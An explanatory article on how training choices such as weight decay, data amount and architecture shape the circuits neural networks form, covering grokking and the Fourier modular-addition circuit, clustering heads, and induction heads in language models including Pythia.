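# How training choices shape the circuits that neural networks form

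## Training recipes, circuits and two ways to explain a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, its weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers choose the procedure, but nobody writes the computation that the finished network performs. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Their subject is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and internal values how it computes its answers. The research described here combines interpretability with the study of training to find out how the settings of a training run (the data, the optimiser, the strength of weight decay and so on) lead to one mechanism rather than another. Most of the detailed results concern small networks that learn modular arithmetic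 and language models that learn to continue repeated text, where researchers know the finished mechanism well enough to look for its early stages during training.

### Loss, gradient descent and test data

Training starts from random weights, called the initialisation. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's answers on the training data are from the right ones. For a network that picks one answer from a list, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the examples. The loss is 0 if the network is certain of the right answer every time, and ln 113, about 4.7, if it always spreads its probability evenly over 113 options.

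Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it computes the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step, and the optimiser is the exact rule that turns gradients into steps. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient on a small random batch of examples by η. Adam, a common alternative, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, so every weight moves by roughly η per step regardless of how large its gradients are. Some experiments use the whole training set at every step, so each step is one epoch, a complete pass through the data.

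Researchers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they can examine the network as it was at step 1,000 or step 10,000. They also hold back test data (some papers call it "validation data"), which the network never trains on. A network with low training loss but poor test accuracy has fitted its training examples without finding a rule that also covers the test examples. The training recipe is everything the trainer sets: the loss, data, architecture, initialisation, optimiser, learning rate and regularisation, which is any pressure towards simpler or smaller weights.

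### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, works on a sequence of tokens: words, pieces of words or, in the arithmetic experiments, whole numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of it on which Barez and colleagues still build. An embedding matrix turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each position in the sequence. Every layer reads the stream and adds its own result back in, so that at the end:

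final stream = embedding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

An attention head moves information between positions. In a language model, it scores the current position and each earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes information from those positions in those proportions. Some of its weights determine which positions it reads from and others determine what it copies, and these two functions can be separated. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (often replacing negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by another matrix. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

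Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can delete one head's contribution, run the rest of the network and see what changes. This is called ablation, and it is the most common test of a claim about a circuit. A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable computation. It is described by its weights and activations (the values it computes on a given input). Barez and colleagues formalise this by treating the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as arrows. A circuit is then a subgraph that contributes to some behaviour.

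### Weight decay

Weight decay, the part of the recipe that comes up most in this research, pulls every weight towards zero at each step, whatever the data. Software libraries used to implement it by adding a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights (an L2 penalty). *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that this penalty and direct shrinking of the weights can produce identical steps with plain SGD, but differ with Adam. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient, so weights that tend to have large gradients shrink less than the others. The paper's remedy, AdamW, leaves the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks the weights separately, which is what "decoupled" means.

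In the form that Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, write out, each step is:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × (Adam's rescaled gradient)

Here λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the factor is 0.999, so a weight that receives no gradient keeps 0.999ⁿ of its size after n steps. It halves in about 693 steps (ln 2 / −ln 0.999) and shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 steps.

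These values are common in grokking experiments, and they produce severe decay. The default λ for *AdamW* in the software library PyTorch is 0.01, which gives a half-life of about 69,000 steps at the same learning rate. *Straight to Zero* (2025), a study of learning-rate schedules, gives 0.1 as the typical value for large language models. That would make the half-life about 6,900 steps, or longer at the lower learning rates that large models often use. The effect of λ also depends on the formula. Loshchilov and Hutter define the basic decay with the factor (1 − λ), without the learning rate, so λ = 1 would erase the old weights at every step, whereas in PyTorch it shrinks them by a thousandth at this learning rate.

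Wang and Aitchison treat the weights under AdamW as a running average of recent updates, over a timescale of about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 1,000 steps in the worked example. After 5,000 steps, an update contributes less than one per cent of what it did when new. So a structure persists in the weights only if the gradient keeps renewing it. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, settles where this renewal balances the decay.

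### Grokking and the induction rule

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. A typical table was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round as on a clock face. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing marked 5 as the neighbour of 6. In the best-known run, the network trained on half the table. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. This sharp rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data is called grokking. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For a table of rearrangements of five objects, when the network saw 25–30% of the entries, removing another 1% of the data increased the median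 time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise more or less together.

The original grokking paper does not support the claim that grokking requires weight decay. Its million-step run used Adam without weight decay. Power and colleagues used AdamW with λ = 1 for most of their other experiments, and found that weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes they tried. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 with λ = 1. Test accuracy rose after about 10,000 steps, and they saw no grokking when they removed regularisation. The two set-ups differ in task, depth and batch size, so both findings can be true, but neither supports a general rule about weight decay.

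The delay also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced the delay on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which are statistical models but not neural networks.

An induction head is an attention head, found in language models, that follows the rule [A, B, ..., A] → B. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, emphasise that the rule applies whatever A and B are, so it doesn't depend on which word pairs were frequent in training. They therefore test for such a head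 by showing the network a sequence of random tokens twice, since memorised statistics of language don't help predict random tokens. They check whether, on the second pass, the head attends to the right place and raises the probability of the right token. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which gives each position information about the token before it. Induction heads appear abruptly in training, around the time of a sudden change in the loss. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a later study of how they form, lists the reason for this abruptness as an open question.

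### Two answers to one question

Suppose a network has learned addition modulo 113 and outputs 5 for 100 + 18. An objective-level explanation accounts for this by the network's loss, data, architecture and learning rule. The network was trained on sums with a loss that penalised wrong answers, and gradient descent changed its weights until the answers came out right. A circuit-level explanation describes the internal computation that produces the outputs. Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds by rotating points on a circle. It represents each number as an angle and uses a Fourier method to combine the two angles and reach the position of the sum.

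Both explanations go further than a description of behaviour, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) characterises as the study of inputs and outputs with the network as a black box. We can use the objective to predict, without examining the network's internals, that training on subtraction instead would tend to produce a network that subtracts, but we need the circuit to predict which components to delete to make the addition fail.

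The objective-level explanation leaves the mechanism open. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,830, and the training loss puts no direct constraint on the answers to the remaining 8,900 or so. A network that stored the training sums and guessed the rest could fit the data as well as one that adds. Both cases appear in grokking runs. The division network of Power and colleagues was almost perfect on its training half near step 1,000 and near step 1,000,000, but it was right about the other half only at the later step. For one of their more complicated operations, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never got past memorisation within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

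More data would not close the gap entirely. A network that gets all 12,769 sums right might still look them up in a table or add by angles, and its answers alone would not reveal which. Those are different mechanisms, but networks with different weights can also share the same mechanism. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing what the network does. A count of weight settings therefore overstates the number of distinct mechanisms.

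A complete recipe, including the random initialisation and the order of the data, determines the final weights, and a computer can find them by running it. But the run produces only a list of numbers and doesn't show which features of the recipe mattered. Explaining that requires some knowledge of the procedure's implicit bias, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

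### From recipe to behaviour

The studies that look for this knowledge try to establish a chain:

training recipe → training path → circuit → behaviour

The training path is the sequence of weights from initialisation to the end of the run. Few studies follow every step from training choices, through the training path, to the circuits that form, and the type of evidence differs between steps.

The link between circuit and behaviour is best established in small networks, because ablation tests it directly. When Nanda and colleagues removed the handful of rotation speeds that their network relies on, accuracy fell to chance. When they removed the other 95%, performance improved slightly. The link is harder to establish in large models. Olsson and colleagues present evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads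 further into a text. They rate this evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones.

To link the training path to the circuit, researchers measure the circuit at successive checkpoints. They often use a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly during training and tracks the circuit before behaviour changes. These measurements show when a circuit forms and in what order its parts appear, but they don't show that one change caused another, since both may share a cause. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing one setting and retraining, or by altering the weights or data partway through a run, and checking whether the circuit changes. Even then, changing one setting usually has more than one effect. For example, a higher weight decay λ both shrinks the weights and shortens the timescale over which AdamW averages its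 updates.

Theory can instead start from the training recipe and work forwards. Some theories predict the result of a new experiment, which can then show them to be wrong. Theorems prove which circuit a recipe will produce, or when it will appear, but they rely on assumptions that full-sized networks seldom meet. Researchers also measure the loss landscape, which is the loss as a surface over all possible weights. These measurements estimate how tightly the loss constrains the weights near the current solution. They can detect a change in the network before anyone knows which circuit to look for, but someone still has to examine the network's internals to find out what changed.

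## Watching the modular-addition circuit form

The network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in 2023 is still the reference case for linking a training recipe to a circuit. They worked out its finished computation in enough detail to search for it in earlier checkpoints. The network reads three tokens, a, b and "=", and gives its answer at the last one. It has a single layer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons (the entries on which the MLP's nonlinear function acts). It was trained on 30% of the possible sums, with the whole training set used at every step, for 40,000 epochs of AdamW with learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1.

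### Addition by rotation

The network's method works because angles wrap round in the same way as modular numbers. Let P be the modulus, 113 in the main experiment, and choose a whole number k, the frequency. The number a then corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. Each increase of one turns a point on the circle through the angle w, and after P increases the point is back at its start. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, so it can't simply add two angles together. It goes through these steps instead:

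1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos wa and sin wa, and b into cos wb and sin wb.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values and combine the products: cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute a score: cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc.
4. The network adds the scores for several frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

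The network can keep cos wc and sin wc in its weights as constants, so scoring the answers takes only a weighted sum. Multiplying a's values by b's is harder, and the network needs its nonlinear parts to do it.

Take P = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, for which the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, w is about 51.4°, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. Their sum is 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the angle for 1. The wrapping happens without any separate step that subtracts 7. In terms of the stored values, cos w(a+b) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4°. The scores for all seven answers are:

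| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38. The next-highest scores are for 0 and 2 at frequency 1, and for 4 and 5 at frequency 2. Adding the two columns gives the right answer a score of 2 and the next-highest answers 0.40, which widens the lead to 1.60.

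With P = 113 and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer scores 0.998, so the lead is about 0.0015. To make the right answer's logit exceed the wrong one's by 10, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 6,500, and weight decay makes such large weights hard to sustain. Combining several frequencies separates the answers with smaller weights. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

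### Evidence for the circuit

A modulus of 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding had appreciable size at six of them, and that later parts of the network used five, which they call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The combined matrix that converts MLP neurons into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with less than 0.55% of its norm left over. Along these directions, cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the MLP's output. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

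The individual parts also fit the description. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to one frequency. Two attention heads each formed products of waves at a single frequency, and the other two together made the embedding's waves larger. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay caused this split by keeping the embedding small, so the network uses two heads to restore the lost size. They did not test this, but if it is right, the training recipe influenced a fairly fine detail of the circuit.

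The researchers used ablations to test whether the network depends on the directions that fit its activations, since a good fit alone doesn't show this. The intact network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than uniform guessing (4.73). Keeping only those ten directions halved the intact network's loss. Accuracy was already perfect, so the halving matters mainly as evidence that the unexplained part of the output wasn't helping.

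### Restricted and excluded loss

Test accuracy stays low for the first 9,000 epochs, so it shows little about what happens during them. Nanda and colleagues therefore turned their ablations into two progress measures and computed them at successive checkpoints.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do using only the Fourier circuit. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies. A memorising circuit should spread across many frequencies, so losing five of them should hardly affect it. A rise in excluded loss therefore indicates that the network has begun to use the Fourier circuit even for sums it had already memorised.

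These measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Training loss stays flat during circuit formation, even as the network changes how it answers the training sums. The network can keep changing after it reaches 100% training accuracy because cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero. The gradient keeps pushing toward larger gaps between the right logit and the others, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. The sum of the squared weights falls gradually during circuit formation and then sharply during cleanup.

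The jump in test accuracy comes during cleanup, after most of the Fourier circuit is in place. Until then, the memorising circuit also contributes to the logits, adding noise on sums outside the training set. Nanda and colleagues checked this by keeping only the key frequencies in the logits at intermediate checkpoints. Accuracy improved, so the network contained a usable general method before its test accuracy jumped. On their account, weight decay then removes the memorising circuit because the Fourier circuit gives the same answers with smaller weights.

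The boundary between circuit formation and cleanup is not sharp, because restricted loss is still falling during cleanup, which means the circuit is still improving. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, an online release of two training runs that has not been peer reviewed, includes a run that repeats the P = 113 recipe and saves a checkpoint every 100 epochs. That network settled on four frequencies, which developed one after another. Frequency 34 formed a clean circle in the embedding by epoch 4,100, frequency 21 by 8,400, frequency 44 by 9,600 and frequency 26 by 10,300. Test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017, before the last circle was clean. The four frequencies together held 12% of the embedding's variance at epoch 1,000, 54% when test accuracy jumped and 92% at the end. Some of the late increase may have come from removing other material, which raises the share of what is left,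 so these figures don't contradict the three-phase account. But they do show that the circuit's proportions were still changing a great deal as accuracy jumped.

Both progress measures also require researchers to know which frequencies the finished network uses before they can look for them at epoch 2,000. To avoid this, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest, but that still assumes a Fourier circuit. They also say they cannot predict when the jump will come. Researchers still use the recipe to test other measures. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) repeats it to track a new quantity, the magnitude potential ratio, through 51 snapshots. Training took 3.7 minutes on one graphics processor, and the measurements took 6.7 hours.

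### What varies between runs

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same recipe but different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random starting weights. All four used the Fourier method with three or four key frequencies, which differed from seed to seed. Every network finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup ended at different times. Smaller changes to the recipe also shift the timing. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) reports on five networks trained with the same architecture and share of data but with a learning rate that varied over the run. They generalised at around epoch 20,000 of 60,000, roughly twice as late as the original.

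Even with a fixed seed, the details of the circuit can vary between runs. An earlier run by 575-lab, with an identical configuration, seed and data split, ended with five frequencies instead of four and a test accuracy of 99.84% instead of 100%. The release attributes this to tiny rounding differences, which arise because the graphics processor can add numbers in a different order each time, and which grew over 40,000 steps. Frequency 6, one of the five in the earlier run, reached 2.8% of the embedding's variance by epoch 9,000 of the later run and then almost vanished. So a complete training recipe determines the final weights only if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. In these runs, the recipe reliably produced the Fourier method but not the same set of frequencies.

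The amount of training data affects whether generalisation is delayed. For P = 113, networks trained on 60% or more of the sums generalised immediately, and those trained on 10% or 20% didn't generalise within 40,000 epochs. With P = 53 and 30% of the sums, Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation at λ = 1, but they did at λ = 5. 575-lab's run, also with P = 53 and λ = 1, used half the sums and passed 90% test accuracy at epoch 1,637. The set-ups aren't identical, but together the results suggest that more data can substitute for stronger weight decay. With P = 401, where 30% of the table is about 48,000 sums, networks generalised immediately at every λ from 0.3 to 8.

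In all of these variations, every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the Fourier method. A network that generalises immediately can therefore end up with the same kind of circuit as one that groks, or generalises only after a delay. Later studies, however, found other algorithms for the same task.

A further experiment showed that limited data produced the delay, but the circuit formed abruptly even without that limit. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, with fresh random sums at every step. Its loss fell in several sudden drops, called phase changes, as it learned to produce the different digits of the answer. Training and test loss fell together because the network almost never saw a sum twice. When they restricted it to 700 sums, the gap between training and test loss appeared.

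### Training without weight decay

When Nanda and colleagues set λ to 0, the network did not grok. Excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the Fourier circuit never formed. Test accuracy alone could not show this, because it can also stay low when a circuit has formed but is masked by memorised answers.

Nanda and colleagues compared two intermediate strengths of weight decay, λ = 0.3 and λ = 3. They report that grokking was slower with the weaker decay, but the epoch counts in their appendix show the opposite, so the direction of the effect is unclear from the paper alone.

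They also replaced weight decay with other regularisers, using three seeds for each setting. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training, produced grokking in all three seeds when it switched off 20% or 50% of the MLP neurons at a time. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, never produced it. They suggest that weight decay and dropout both favour spreading a computation over many neurons, which the Fourier method requires, while an L1 penalty favours using few. However, they added the L1 penalty to the loss, whereas AdamW applies weight decay directly to the weights, so the shape of the penalty wasn't the only difference. They also tried only three strengths of L1 penalty, 1, 10 and 100, and a weaker one might have behaved differently.

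The networks trained with dropout used between five and nine frequencies. Unlike the other networks' embeddings, theirs were not concentrated on a few frequencies. At 20% dropout, the Fourier description explained only 71 to 74% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues think that these networks needed longer training, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of what it computes. With dropout as the regulariser, the networks still used a recognisable Fourier method, but carried it out less neatly.

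### Clustering heads

When a network's vectors have 128 dimensions, researchers have to choose measurements that summarise what is happening. In *Clustering Head*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) avoided this by training a transformer whose vectors have only two entries, so they could plot every vector as a point and make a video of the whole training run. The work is also listed in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*.

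Their task is sparse modular addition. The network reads 12 tokens, each of them 0 or 1 in the simplest version, and has to output the sum of the first five modulo 2. The answer doesn't depend on the order of the first five tokens or on the other seven, and the circuit they call a clustering head uses both facts. It gives the first five positions the same position vector, so their order makes no difference, and it attends only to those positions. The resulting vector depends only on how many of the five tokens are 1. That number runs from 0 to 5, so all 4,096 inputs fall into six clusters, and the MLP only has to assign each cluster to the answer 0 or 1.

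Trained networks often fell short of this ideal. In some, the irrelevant positions received some attention, but the weights that determine what attention copies cancelled its effect. Others had more than six clusters because they had learned only part of the pattern. The final attention pattern resembled the initial one, which Odonnat and colleagues take as a sign that initialisation is crucial in determining which variant forms. The resemblance is consistent with this, but a direct test would change the initial attention and hold everything else fixed.

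The training loss typically fell in two stages. During the first drop in one run, the vectors that summarise each sequence had no clear structure at epoch 244 but had formed clusters by epoch 260. The weights had drifted with little effect before this drop, and they all moved quickly during it. The second drop came at around epoch 365, as the MLP learned to assign the clusters to the right answers. This time the MLP's weights moved steadily, and the loss fell because the boundaries between its answers shifted across the clusters. A sudden drop in the loss is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change in the weights.

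Odonnat and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gradient that shrinks as the network's errors shrink, which fits the steep early drop and the gentler later one. But the bound only allows large gradients early in training. It doesn't guarantee them or explain why the clusters form when they do.

Odonnat and colleagues' films also show what causes loss spikes, which are brief, sharp rises in the loss. Their architecture contains a normalisation layer that rescales each vector to length 1. If a vector already has length 1, a step of 0.02 changes its direction by about one degree at most. If its length is 0.01, the same step can carry it through zero and reverse its direction, so every later part of the network receives a very different input. They traced other spikes to the MLP, where large or strongly correlated weights had placed a boundary between answers very close to a cluster of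 inputs, so a small movement pushed many of them across it. Both kinds of spike depend on a combination of architecture and step size. As a possible remedy, they propose smoothing the normalisation near zero. Nanda and colleagues left normalisation out of their network, so the first kind of spike cannot occur there.

### Order and cause

Checkpoints show that the modular-addition network was building its Fourier circuit long before its test accuracy jumped. Restricted loss fell well before the jump, and excluded loss rose over thousands of epochs. This rules out the explanation that the network found the Fourier method by random search, in which case restricted loss should have stayed high until the jump.

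Nanda and colleagues infer from the falling weight norm that weight decay probably drives circuit formation. But the norm would also fall if the gradient built the Fourier circuit for some other reason and the memorising circuit then shrank because it was no longer needed. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) models the training of a simplified transformer on modular addition as the result of two tendencies, clustering and alignment. A particle simulation supports the model, but the paper gives only a qualitative argument for where the two tendencies come from.

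The run with λ = 0 tests weight decay more directly. It supports the claim that this network needs decay, or a substitute such as dropout, to form the circuit. It can't test whether decay also causes the cleanup, because the network did not form a Fourier circuit that could replace its memorised answers.

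## Watching induction heads form in language models

Researchers can't reverse-engineer a whole language model as they did the modular-addition network. But they understand the induction circuit, which combines a previous-token head with an induction head, well enough to look for it in checkpoints.

### How the two heads work together

An attention head scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of that position's key vector with the current position's query vector. The score is large when the two vectors point the same way. In a first-layer head, the key depends only on the token at its own position, not on the token before it, so a query can match "sat" but not "whatever followed 'cat'".

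The induction circuit solves this in three steps. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat":

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it. At "sat", it copies the identity of "cat" into the residual stream. It writes this along different directions from those that hold the position's own token, so later layers can read the two separately.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, forms its query from the current token, the second "cat". Its key weights read the directions that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at "sat" encodes "cat". The query and key match, and the head attends to "sat".
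3. The induction head's output weights read the token at the attended position and raise the logit for that token, "sat".

The rule works for any pair of tokens because matching uses only the token before the attended position and copying uses only the token at that position.

In small models without MLPs, researchers can check this from the weights alone. Multiplying the weights along the path through both heads gives a table W, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for tokens A and X is the score the induction head gives to a position preceded by X when the current token is A. The diagonal holds each token's score against itself, and the sum of the diagonal equals the sum of W's eigenvalues. Olsson and colleagues use this sum to track matching during training, since a large positive value means tokens tend to match themselves.

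In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a separate test on two-layer models. He replaced each head's attention scores with idealised ones and compared the resulting damage with the damage from deleting the head. Perfect previous-token attention preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. A simple version of the induction rule preserved about 65% of the induction head's contribution, and adding matches on two preceding tokens preserved another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

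The same behaviour can come from a different circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one. This circuit needs position information in the residual stream, which the architecture of their own models doesn't put there. So how an architecture represents position can determine which induction circuits are possible.

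### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the founding observation in March 2022 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research. They examined 34 transformers at successive checkpoints. The small models had one to six layers, trained on about 10 billion tokens, and had 200 checkpoints each. The six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable values) but had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each. On their test with repeated random tokens, a head's prefix-matching score was the share of its attention that went to the right token.

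In models with more than one layer, high-scoring heads appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or about 1 to 3 billion in the small models. The loss curve had a bump in this window, where the loss fell more steeply than just before or after. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their loss curves had no bump.

In-context learning improved in the same window. The researchers' in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context. Average loss was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss) lower at position 500 than at position 50 before the phase change, and about 0.4 nats lower after it. A 0.4-nat difference means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position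 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49).

The final gap was almost the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage in the first ten tokens, and the score ignores everything before the 50th. Similar gaps therefore don't mean that the two models are equally good at using context.

The change is also visible in individual predictions. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that appears several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would produce both effects.

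### Which evidence is causal

Olsson and colleagues grade each line of evidence separately, both for their main claim about most in-context learning and for the weaker claim that induction heads account for some of it. These are their grades for the weaker claim:

| Evidence | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
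| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Deleting induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Not graded | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help with later tokens | Strong, mechanistic | Medium, mechanistic |
| Small and large models show similar measurements | Not graded | Analogy |

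The strongest evidence comes from deleting the induction heads. In small attention-only models, this removed almost all in-context learning at points from the start of the phase change to the end of training. In small models with MLPs, the researchers think the evidence only suggests that induction heads account for most in-context learning, because attention and MLP layers working together could also produce it.

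The published measurements come from deleting what a head contributes to later outputs while leaving later heads' attention patterns unchanged. If a previous-token head were deleted this way, the induction head would still attend to the right place, so the measurements give little evidence of how much the circuit depends on its first half.

For large models, the evidence that the two changes are connected is mostly their timing, and a coincidence is more likely with only 15 checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues also say the two changes might have a common cause. The phase change might be when a model learns to combine layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other useful circuits at once.

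Even the deletions can't show which part of the training recipe produced the circuit. For that, the researchers had to change the recipe.

### Smeared keys

An ordinary transformer needs two layers for induction because the key at a position doesn't record the token before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle with a small change to the architecture, which they call smeared keys. Each head gets one extra trainable number, α, and the key at position j becomes a mixture:

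new key at j = σ(α) × key at j + (1 − σ(α)) × key at j − 1

Training sets α, and the function σ converts it into a mixing proportion between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is 1, the head is ordinary. When it is 0, the key at "sat" is the key for "cat", so a single head can match on the preceding token and copy the current one.

If the phase change depends on induction heads, smeared keys should let a one-layer model go through it and make it happen earlier in a two-layer model. With smeared keys, the one-layer model went through a phase change, while the ordinary one-layer model never did, and the two-layer model went through its phase change earlier than the ordinary two-layer model.

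Each smeared-key model had a control trained in the same way, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Yet the phase change came at a different time when the architecture differed, so the data order and training schedule can't determine its timing by themselves. The schedule may still affect the timing, because the learning rate in the small models was rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens and their phase change began at about 1 billion. The result also suggests that an ordinary two-layer model spends part of the time before the phase change learning to pass previous-token information between its layers.

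The one-layer result also weakens the common-cause explanation. A model with one attention layer can't combine attention heads across layers, so learning to combine them can't explain its improvement. But in a deep model, induction heads and other combinations of heads could still form together.

The experiment has limits, including that the researchers trained each model only once. They say the phase change comes earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but the smeared-key models they present have only one or two layers. Smeared keys also give every head access to pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could help with tasks other than induction. Later experiments that clamp parts of the circuit during training, or reweight the data, separate these effects more precisely.

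### Pythia over 300 billion tokens

Researchers outside AI companies seldom have checkpoints from large training runs. The main exception is Pythia, a set of open language models that the non-profit research group EleutherAI released with 154 checkpoints each. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 300 billion tokens of training.

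They studied four simple tasks. In one, called indirect object identification, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much each connection between components mattered to the task, then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the activations on all connections outside it with activations from an altered sentence, such as one where Mary gives the drink.

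In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, whatever the model's size. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned the name task. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it more slowly.

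After the circuits formed, individual heads kept changing roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head helped to continue sequences such as "11, 12" and lost that role near the end of training, when a head in a later layer took it over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

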